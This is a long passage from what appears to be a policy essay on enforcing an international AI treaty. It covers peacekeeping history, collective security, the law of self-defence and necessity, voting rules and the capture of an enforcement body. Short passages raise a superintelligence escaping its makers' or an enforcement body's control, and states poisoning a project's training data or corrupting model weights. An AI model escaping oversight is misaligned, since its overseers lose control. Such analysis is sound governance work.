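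However, the bombing could not stop Serbian forces from going house to house, and during the campaign they drove around 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands. Milošević gave in only in June. By then Russia was pressing him to settle, and NATO had approved a force of 50,000 for the province's borders, which it refused to call an invasion force (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victory in Kosovo*). Historians still disagree about what changed his mind. Most of the refugees went home within weeks of the Serbian withdrawal, so the campaign reversed expulsions it had failed to prevent.

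The intervention in Libya was the fastest of the four. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's troops were approaching Benghazi, the centre of a rebellion. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation, with Russia and China abstaining. Two days later French aircraft hit Gaddafi's column outside the city. Conditions for intervention were unusually good, because NATO had bases across the Mediterranean, tanks on a desert road are easy to see, and no great power would protect Gaddafi.

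The campaign in Libya lasted seven months, until rebels had killed Muammar Gaddafi. By 2014 the country was back in civil war. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. Russia and China cited the Libyan campaign when they vetoed resolutions on Syria, so the rescue of Benghazi probably made the Security Council less willing to act elsewhere.

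Outside the UN, the armies that ended genocides have mostly had their own reasons to fight. The Allies ended the Holocaust by conquering Germany, and Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979 after Khmer Rouge attacks on Vietnamese villages. In Rwanda, the rebels ended the killing by winning the civil war.

### Eighteen months of warning in Sudan

Nobody could blame surprise or distance for what happened in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. A joint UN and African Union mission, with up to 26,000 soldiers and police, left the Darfur region at the end of 2020. Civil war broke out in 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias behind Darfur's earlier massacres. In 2024 the RSF besieged El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur.

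That June the Security Council demanded an end to the siege but sent nobody to enforce it. In September UN investigators called for a force to protect civilians. Sudan's government rejected this, and Guterres told the Council in October that the conditions for such a force did not exist. In November Russia vetoed a resolution on a ceasefire and the protection of civilians. Over the following year, researchers published satellite images of the earth wall the RSF was building around the city.

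Sudan's Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher, in Darfur, on 26 October 2025. The UN's human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in three days, and in February 2026 UN investigators reported that the campaign against the city's non-Arab communities bore the hallmarks of genocide. Governments responded with condemnations, an inquiry and sanctions on commanders. The siege before the city's capture lasted many times longer than a rapid force would have needed to reach Darfur, but no one was willing to order one there.

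It would also have faced weapons that Dallaire's troops did not. A drone strike killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher a month before the city fell. In December 2025 another killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers at a UN base in Kadugli. Any new protection force would need air defences that peacekeepers have rarely had.

### What the statistics show

Peacekeeping has a better record than its famous disasters suggest. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared monthly UN personnel numbers in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008 with civilian killings. They found that armed groups killed fewer civilians when the UN sent more troops and police. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2014), in *Beyond Keeping Peace*, found that troops reduced battle deaths but police and unarmed observers did not. By their estimate, published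 by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, a war averaged almost 22 battle deaths a month without UN troops and about six with 10,000 troops, a fall of nearly three quarters.

Other research also suggests that peacekeeping works. The political scientist Page Fortna told Legatis (2011), in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, that it halves the risk that a country returns to war. Kathman and Michelle Benson found that missions of around 10,000 troops also make a negotiated settlement more likely, according to the University at Buffalo's *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions* (2019). Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the quantitative studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and think researchers should now study how and when peacekeeping works, rather than whether it does.

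The main difficulty is that the UN does not choose its missions at random. Peacekeepers will look more effective than they are if the UN tends to send them where a war is already dying down, and less effective if it sends them to the worst places. Chae describes a dispute over this problem in *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. Matthew Kocher re-examined the 2013 data and found that violence usually fell before the peacekeepers arrived, perhaps because fighters expected them. Hultman and her co-authors had already allowed for the date of the Council's decision to send a mission, and their result held.

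To isolate the effect of peacekeeping, Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek used shifts of power within the Security Council that were unrelated to the wars. They found that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels more than killings by governments. Hanne Fjelde and colleagues found the same difference when they studied local deployments. Peacekeepers depend on the host government for access and information, so they hesitate to confront it.

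The statistics support sending large missions to protect civilians from rebels, but they provide little evidence about fighting a state that is killing its own people, and governments have organised many of the worst genocides. Rwanda lost perhaps 250,000 people in two weeks, and we shouldn't expect an average from much smaller wars to hold at that scale.

### An emergency service for the UN

In 2006 a group of scholars and campaigners proposed a UN Emergency Peace Service to shorten the time between a decision to send troops and their arrival. It would have roughly 12,000 to 18,000 soldiers, police and civilian specialists, who would work directly for the UN and train together at permanent bases. The first would leave within 48 hours of the Security Council's approval. Its supporters estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to set up and $1 billion a year to run.

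On 17 May 1994 the Council approved a force of 5,500 for Rwanda. Nineteen governments had told the UN that they had troops on standby, but none agreed to send them. Because each government can still refuse, such pledges are not hard military capacity. A UN service could have left that week. Most of the victims were already dead, but about 150,000 Tutsi died after late April, so it might have saved tens of thousands of people. It could not have helped in April, when the Council was voting to shrink the mission, or at El Fasher, where the Council never voted to send anyone.

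The service would also be limited by its size. Its soldiers would be a first wave, and larger national forces would have to relieve them within months. Without relief, they could end up as badly outnumbered as the Dutch at Srebrenica. Europe's experience suggests that governments may be unwilling to use such troops. The European Union had battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on standby from 2007 but never sent one into a crisis.

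### Stopping invasions

In the best-known wars between states, collective security has mostly worked only when no great power was the aggressor or its protector, though some exceptions are instructive.

| War | Position of the great powers | Collective response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931 | Japan was the aggressor | An inquiry and a vote of censure | Japan kept Manchuria and left the League |
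| Abyssinia, 1935 | Italy was the aggressor | Sanctions that left out oil | Italy conquered the country in seven months |
| Korea, 1950 | The Soviet Union and China backed the aggressor | An American-led army under the UN flag | Invasion reversed, at the price of war with China |
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France attacked alongside Israel | American financial pressure, then UN peacekeepers | The attackers withdrew |
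| Iran, 1980 | Several powers later helped Iraq, the aggressor | Calls for a ceasefire | Eight years of war |
| Kuwait, 1990 | None protected Iraq | A coalition of about 700,000 troops | Iraq driven out |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia was the aggressor | Sanctions, and weapons for Ukraine | War still going on in late 2026 |

When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations sent a commission that reached the region only after Japan had set up a puppet state there. The League moved faster against Italy, naming it the aggressor within a week of the invasion of Abyssinia and imposing sanctions the next month. But Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler, so they kept selling him oil and left the Suez Canal open to his troopships, though the British navy could have closed it. The League failed to stop Mussolini because stronger states were unwilling to fight a country they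 hoped to have as an ally, not because any member used a veto.

The Security Council could act over Korea because the Soviet Union happened to be boycotting it, in protest at the exclusion of Communist China. Two days after North Korea invaded, the Council recommended that members help the South. Sixteen countries eventually sent combat troops, most of them American. They drove the invaders back, then pushed on towards the Chinese border, and China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to stop them. President Truman refused to carry the war into China. The war probably killed more than two million people and ended in 1953 close to the original border. South Korea survived, but the Soviet absence had allowed the Council to commit the UN to a war against a great power's ally, and within months the UN was fighting that power, China, as well.

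The war over Kuwait comes closest to how the Charter was supposed to work, but few future wars will have such favourable conditions. The Soviet Union voted for force against Iraq, a longstanding customer for its weapons, and China abstained. Saudi Arabia offered bases, the fighting took place in open desert, and every industrial country cared about the oil.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the next day vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. The General Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, but President Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight, saying that a direct war between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. Foreign weapons and money have kept Ukraine fighting for more than four years. Arming the victim is probably the most that outsiders will do against a nuclear-armed aggressor, and it works only if the victim has a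 capable army.

Suez is the main exception. Britain and France both had vetoes and used them, yet they withdrew within weeks because the United States refused to support the pound until they did. A great power can therefore be stopped without military force if it depends on a stronger one. Today's equivalent might be a country that relies on American chips. Collective action is possible when there is no hostile great power, but a strong state still has to want it. In the war between Iran and Iraq, for example, no great power was the aggressor, but outsiders saw little to gain from stopping it.

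Collective force reversed the invasions of South Korea and Kuwait, but the prospect of it deterred neither. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea out of his description of the American defence perimeter in Asia. A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on Arab border disputes. Neither invader had much reason to expect a collective military response. A body that limits AI weapons could give a clearer warning if members pledged troops in advance, provided it was clear that the strongest members would honour the pledge.

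### What a modest force could do in a global war

A small force works best before a war or after one. From 1993 to 1999, about 1,000 UN soldiers watched Macedonia's borders during wars elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia, and the fighting did not spread to Macedonia during those years. The mission ended when China vetoed its renewal, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. After the Suez war, 6,000 peacekeepers supervised the withdrawal of the invading forces and then kept Egypt and Israel apart for a decade. In May 1967 Egypt told the peacekeepers to leave, and war followed within three weeks.

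An AI body with 10,000 or 15,000 troops could do similar work, such as guarding inspectors at a data centre whose owner had agreed to inspections, holding an airport while civilians escaped, or protecting one city from a militia. In a country with Rwanda's population, 5,000 soldiers would be fewer than one for every thousand people. Even forces of this size are hard to pay for. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would send home about a quarter of its roughly 50,000 peacekeepers because it lacked money.

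Small forces can also serve as a tripwire, meaning that an attack on them would bring in stronger armies. Since 2017 NATO has kept multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states. Each began with around 1,000 soldiers, far too few to stop a Russian invasion, but Russia could not overrun them without killing troops from several allies, including nuclear-armed Britain. The Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica were meant to deter in much the same way, but the Bosnian Serbs guessed correctly that nobody would come to their aid. A tripwire force for an AI body would also depend on whether governments were willing and able to respond to an attack on it.

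An international body could not push back a great power's invasion without the great powers' own armies. Expelling Iraq, a middling power without nuclear weapons, from Kuwait took about 700,000 troops. The only coalition that has defeated great powers pursuing conquest and genocide was the wartime alliance of 1942, which called itself the United Nations. It won after tens of millions of people had died, and its enemies did not have the atomic bomb.

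Collective security rests on members' promise to act together against an aggressor, and that promise becomes self-defeating when the aggressor is a nuclear power. If China and the United States began to bomb each other's data centres, members who kept the promise would have to join a war between nuclear states, and many of them would disagree about who had started it. The Universal Global Peace Treaty has the same difficulty, because it would also send its hardest cases to the UN.

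Such a body would be more useful as a go-between. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the UN's acting secretary-general, U Thant, asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American blockade and Kennedy to avoid a confrontation at sea. Both accepted, which gave them a little time. U Thant also offered UN inspectors to confirm that the missiles had gone. Fidel Castro refused to let them in, so American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of the departing ships.

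## Who may lawfully order force, and who restrains the enforcer?

Fidel Castro could turn UN inspectors away in 1962 because Cuba had not agreed to the deal between Kennedy and Khrushchev. A state outside an AI treaty would have the same right to refuse inspectors, because under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If 150 countries banned large training runs and Iceland stayed out, an Icelandic company could start one without breaking the ban.

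The 150 members could not authorise one another to bomb Iceland either. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects Iceland from attack, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any other treaty that UN members sign. A Bocconi University commentary on the strikes against Iran calls the ban on force "non-derogable", meaning that states cannot agree among themselves to set it aside. MIRI's draft treaty therefore cannot create a right to strike outsiders. Article XII of the draft claims that this right already exists under Article 51 of the Charter, so the legality of such strikes depends on whether the general law on force supports that claim.

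### Permission from the Security Council

Security Council approval would be the safest legal ground for using force, because nearly every state belongs to the UN and has promised to carry out the Council's decisions. Resolution 1540 already requires all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, whatever treaties they have signed. The Council could likewise turn an AI treaty's limits into duties for non-members, then authorise force against a state that broke them.

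The Council has not come close to this. It has debated AI repeatedly, issued statements and held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The Stimson Center notes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

Old resolutions are a weak basis for using force because states may disagree about whether they still apply. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this revived the Security Council's 1990 permission to use force. France and Russia replied that only the Council could decide that. A resolution on AI should therefore state who decides whether a breach has occurred and when any permission to use force expires.

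### Defence against an attack about to happen

In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later said that self-defence could justify this only if the need for it was "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Lawyers still use his formula to judge force that comes before an attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, finds that only a minority now think a state must wait to be attacked, and that only a minority support preventive force.

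Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, argues that a state may lawfully strike first only if the other side has prepared its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. In his view, Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967 was lawful for this reason. An AI training run would meet neither condition, because the system is not ready until training ends and the government may never have decided to attack anyone.

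A looser reading supports Article XII better. As Just Security notes, Webster's formula requires the need to act, not the threat itself, to be instant. If a training run will finish on Friday and nobody can stop the resulting system afterwards, members could argue that the need is instant on Thursday, even if the harm comes a year later. This argument works fairly well against a government that is building a superintelligence to conquer its neighbours. But MIRI's drafters mainly fear a superintelligence that accidentally escapes its makers' control. Self-defence is a right against armed attack, and an unintended escape is hard to classify as one.

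The *Caroline* test would cover a much narrower case. If members intercepted an order to attack their power grids that night with a finished AI system, they could strike the machines running it if no gentler method would stop the attack.

### Defence against a later danger

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States joined a unanimous Security Council in condemning the raid, saying that a country's capacity to destroy another was not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who used to help draft American letters to the Council, argues that the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory, even to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

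Its arguments about Iran have come closer to doing so. On 10 March 2026 the United States told the Council that it had attacked in defence of itself and Israel (McBrien, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*, 2026). It gave a fuller explanation in a memorandum of 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The government argued that it had been in conflict with Iran for years, that the ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause, and that a state needs no new justification for each strike in a continuing war. It did not rely on a claim that an attack was imminent. Just Security had already objected that this argument confuses the rules on how to fight a war with the rules on whether to start one.

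A footnote to the memorandum goes further, arguing that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the "last effective opportunity" to protect its people may come before the weapon exists. Article XII rests on almost the same argument, with superintelligence in place of the missile. However, the footnote concerns a government that had called for Israel's destruction for decades, while Article XII could be used against a country such as Iceland, with which no member would have a continuing war.

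Most international lawyers reject even the legal case for attacking Iran. More than 100 experts based in the United States signed a letter that called the February strikes a clear violation of the Charter (Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*). Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) had reached the same conclusion about the June 2025 strikes and placed the burden of proof on the attackers. A minority disagrees. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, compares Israel's June 2025 attack with its 1967 attack and argues that both were lawful.

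Governments were more forgiving of the 2026 attack than lawyers were. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was not the time to lecture allies, while Spain and Italy rejected the attack's legality. Shany and Cohen think the idea that a war can be "illegal but legitimate", familiar from Kosovo, may be returning. They also see signs of an older right of self-preservation, under which a state whose survival is at stake may ignore the usual rules. That right would suit Article XII very well, but they consider it highly open to abuse. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that the attack was a war of aggression.

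Members could not count on the same forgiveness for a strike on an AI project. Shany and Cohen attribute that forgiveness partly to Iran's massacre of protesters in January 2026 and its threats against its neighbours. Few governments would excuse an attack on a data centre in Iceland, even if it were as dangerous as one in Iran.

An unlawful strike can also give the target a right to fight back. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's immediate response against Israeli military sites and American forces began as lawful self-defence. A non-member whose data centre was bombed could make the same claim and ask its allies to help.

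### Necessity

In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The UN's International Law Commission later used the case to illustrate necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Necessity fits a careless AI project better than self-defence does, because it doesn't require hostile intent.

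Necessity can't excuse aggression, because the International Law Commission's rules don't accept it as an excuse for breaching a norm that states may never set aside. Some lawyers leave room for force too slight to count as aggression, but bombing a data centre in a foreign country would be hard to present that way, unlike bombing the *Torrey Canyon*, an abandoned wreck at sea.

Necessity might excuse milder sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could poison a project's training data or corrupt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If this damaged no equipment and hurt nobody, many lawyers would not call it a use of force, although it might still be illegal without a legal excuse such as necessity.

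Members might also argue that the host government had broken a duty of its own. According to Just Security, states arguably must take care over AI agents that people develop on their territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) searches existing law, including the human right to life, for a duty to regulate AI. If such a duty exists, members could respond to a breach with sanctions that would otherwise violate their trade agreements, but not with military force. New general rules would make the duty clearer. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent legal work.

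### What members can agree to in advance

A state may invite foreign troops onto its soil, so members of a treaty can agree to measures against themselves that they could not lawfully impose on outsiders. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. An AI treaty could likewise let the body enter a member's registered data centres, cut off their power, seize the chips and, as a last resort, destroy them.

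Consent to the use of force is most likely to hold up when it is precise. A government that had accepted the destruction of a listed building, after a defined breach and a vote, could hardly claim to be the victim of aggression. Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much vaguer, because it lets any member take whatever action is "necessary and proportionate". Another article lets the Executive Council amend the whole treaty by its own consensus. The United States and China could therefore broaden the permission to use force without asking anyone else, and it is doubtful that other members would have consented to the broader version.

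Members also can't obtain consent by threatening an unlawful strike. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined because of a threat of force that violated the UN Charter. If the coalition threatened to strike Iceland's data centre unless Iceland signed, the signature might have no legal effect.

A government might withdraw its consent while the aircraft were on their way. Lawyers disagree about whether it can do so if it consented in a treaty that is still in force. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it relied on a 1960 treaty that allowed it to restore the island's constitutional order, but the UN Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. The African Union was more cautious with Burundi. Its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops in December 2015, but Burundi objected and the union's leaders declined to send them.

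Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The MIRI draft does provide otherwise, because states that have left remain subject to Protective Actions. Such a clause could probably preserve limited duties, such as five more years of inspections, just as many investment treaties protect existing investors for ten years or more after a state leaves. It is much less likely to preserve a permanent permission to bomb a state that now objects. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those under its own powers, and they did not authorise force. The draft's rule that the chips must go during the notice year is safer, because the state's consent still applies then.

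### Two kinds of mistake

A vote by the AI body can prevent an unwise strike but cannot make an unlawful one lawful. Under any decision rule, members may ignore a real danger or act on a false or self-serving claim.

Suppose a council has nine members, including the United States and China. Each member independently votes for a strike with a probability of 80 per cent if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it is not. The table compares four rules. The third column assumes that either the United States or China protects the target and always votes no. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that misleading evidence makes a harmless site look as dangerous to all nine members as a real threat would. All these figures are invented.

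| Rule | Strikes a real danger | Same, if a great power protects the target | Strikes a harmless site | Same, with possible misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must agree | 13% | 0% | almost 0% | 0.7% |
| Six of nine, with American and Chinese vetoes | 62% | 0% | almost 0% | 3% |
| Six of nine, no veto | 91% | 80% | almost 0% | 5% |
| Any member may act, with review later | almost 100% | almost 100% | 61% | 63% |

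A body that requires consensus fails to act against most real dangers. A government with a dishonest motive needs nobody else's agreement if any member may act, as under Article XII, but it would have to persuade five others under the six-vote rule without a veto. This six-vote rule performs best overall, but the United States and China would probably refuse it because the other members could outvote them.

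Misleading evidence matters more than which of the three voting rules is used. Under the six-vote rule without a veto, it raises the chance of hitting a harmless site from less than one in 10,000 to almost one in 20. Adding voters would not help much if they all read the same false report.

Members can use different voting rules for different measures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand an inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft instead requires both the United States and China to agree before an inspection can start. The chemical weapons rule suits AI inspections better, because a mistaken inspection does far less damage than a mistaken strike.

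The UN has also reversed the default in a vote on sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. They returned in September 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI body could let inspections and sanctions begin unless its members voted against them, but require six votes out of nine for a strike.

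Some emergencies leave no time for a vote. A legal scholar quoted in JUSTICE accepts that a threatened state must decide for itself when to act, but wants "an impartial body" to judge afterwards whether it was right. That judgment can take many years. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the International Court of Justice found in 2003 that this was not lawful self-defence, but awarded Iran nothing. Review would deter misuse better if the attacker had to deposit money for compensation beforehand and lost it if its evidence proved inadequate.

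### Iraq in 2003

The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers had warned that they could not verify Curveball's story, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied.

Powell also told the Council that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department thought, correctly, that the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. Documents about a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries, as the head of the IAEA told the Council on 7 March.

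Consulting more governments would not have corrected the mistake about Iraq, because French and German intelligence also suspected that it still had some forbidden weapons. Even so, the Security Council reached the better decision, as most members wanted to give the inspectors more time. The United States and Britain could not find nine votes for a new resolution, and France threatened a veto. The two governments invaded anyway, so even a good voting rule restrains the strongest members only as long as they choose to follow it.

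An AI body could still learn from how the evidence went wrong. It could give the engineers who know the technology best the right to attach a written dissent to any case for force, and let its own staff question important informants directly. It could also separate the people who establish the facts from those who plan the strike. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements, including the IAEA, for lessons that apply to AI. The IAEA's inspectors had no war plan to defend in 2003, which probably made it easier for them to report that they had found nothing.

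### Who gets to keep advanced AI

Many states could resent an AI treaty for having unequal rules, as they resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's draft sets the same limits for everyone but gives the United States and China more authority. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Kenyan laboratory would have to show its code and training data to the technical body, which would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. American and Chinese companies could also keep using powerful models they had trained before the ban.

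An opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch defends the UN's slower talks on AI because every country has a seat. AI will change schools, hospitals and labour markets even in countries that build no powerful models, and the piece argues that those countries should help write the rules.

One reply is that members can share the benefits without sharing the most dangerous systems. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, uses civilian nuclear power as the model. Its director of studies, Paul Scharre, told CyberScoop that countries in such an arrangement could use very capable models for scientific discovery but not to make biological weapons. Customers would benefit but remain dependent, because a supplier could cut them off during a dispute.

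A ban on superintelligence would burden the United States and China the most, because their companies are closest to building it, while Kenya would gain as much safety as anyone. This holds only if both countries stop developing it. The nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute. It proposes reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might weaken national sovereignty.

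If the great powers controlled that monopoly, the fairness objection would be very strong. It is weaker against a ban that also covers the great powers, especially if the other members can vote on the limits and leave at once when a great power breaks them. Enforcement would still be unequal, because bombing a data centre in Texas would be more dangerous for the enforcer than bombing one in Nairobi.

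### If someone captures the body

A government or a small group could take control of a body meant to serve all its members. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant new inspections there. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget and threatened to withhold its share. Members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

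Capture can also happen in secret. During the 1990s American intelligence officers used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American newspapers revealed in January 1999. Saddam Hussein's suspicion of the inspectors was therefore partly justified.

MIRI's draft offers little protection against this. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the technical body's regular budget and appoint its director-general, whom they could also recall. Together the two countries would control the body from the first day, though neither could easily capture it alone.

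A body with an army, or with the only superintelligence, could also escape everyone's control. Its leaders might ignore its members, who would be too weak to remove them. Safeguards would have to take effect before the members lose that power, and they are much more useful if outsiders can check them.

Physical limits are the easiest to check. If the charter allowed the body 40 aircraft and 10,000 AI chips, inspectors from rival countries could count both and use satellites to look for extra bases and data centres. Outsiders could use public accounts to check that no state paid more than, say, a tenth of the budget. A rule that the director-general serves one fixed term and can be dismissed only by a court would be just as visible, and would have protected Bustani.

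Secret evidence is harder to check, but the body could prove that nobody had changed it. Before a strike, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. A court could later confirm that it was reading the same evidence the leaders had seen. This would expose a forgery made after the strike, but not evidence that was false from the start, like Curveball's.

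The body's own AI is the hardest part to check. *Treaty-Following AI* explores AI agents that follow their users' instructions except where this would violate a chosen treaty. An agent that controlled the body's missiles could refuse to fire at a target the council had not approved. Outsiders would have to confirm that this agent, not an altered copy, controlled the missiles, and that it interpreted the treaty as a judge would. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how developers build and release leading AI systems. Such audits would be harder to apply to secret military software, so members should still count the body's missiles.

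An outside body could also monitor the enforcer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly might be well suited to setting limits or reviewing past strikes, but it would probably be too slow to approve an urgent strike. It would need its own technical staff and access to the original evidence, or the enforcer could mislead it by choosing what evidence to show it.
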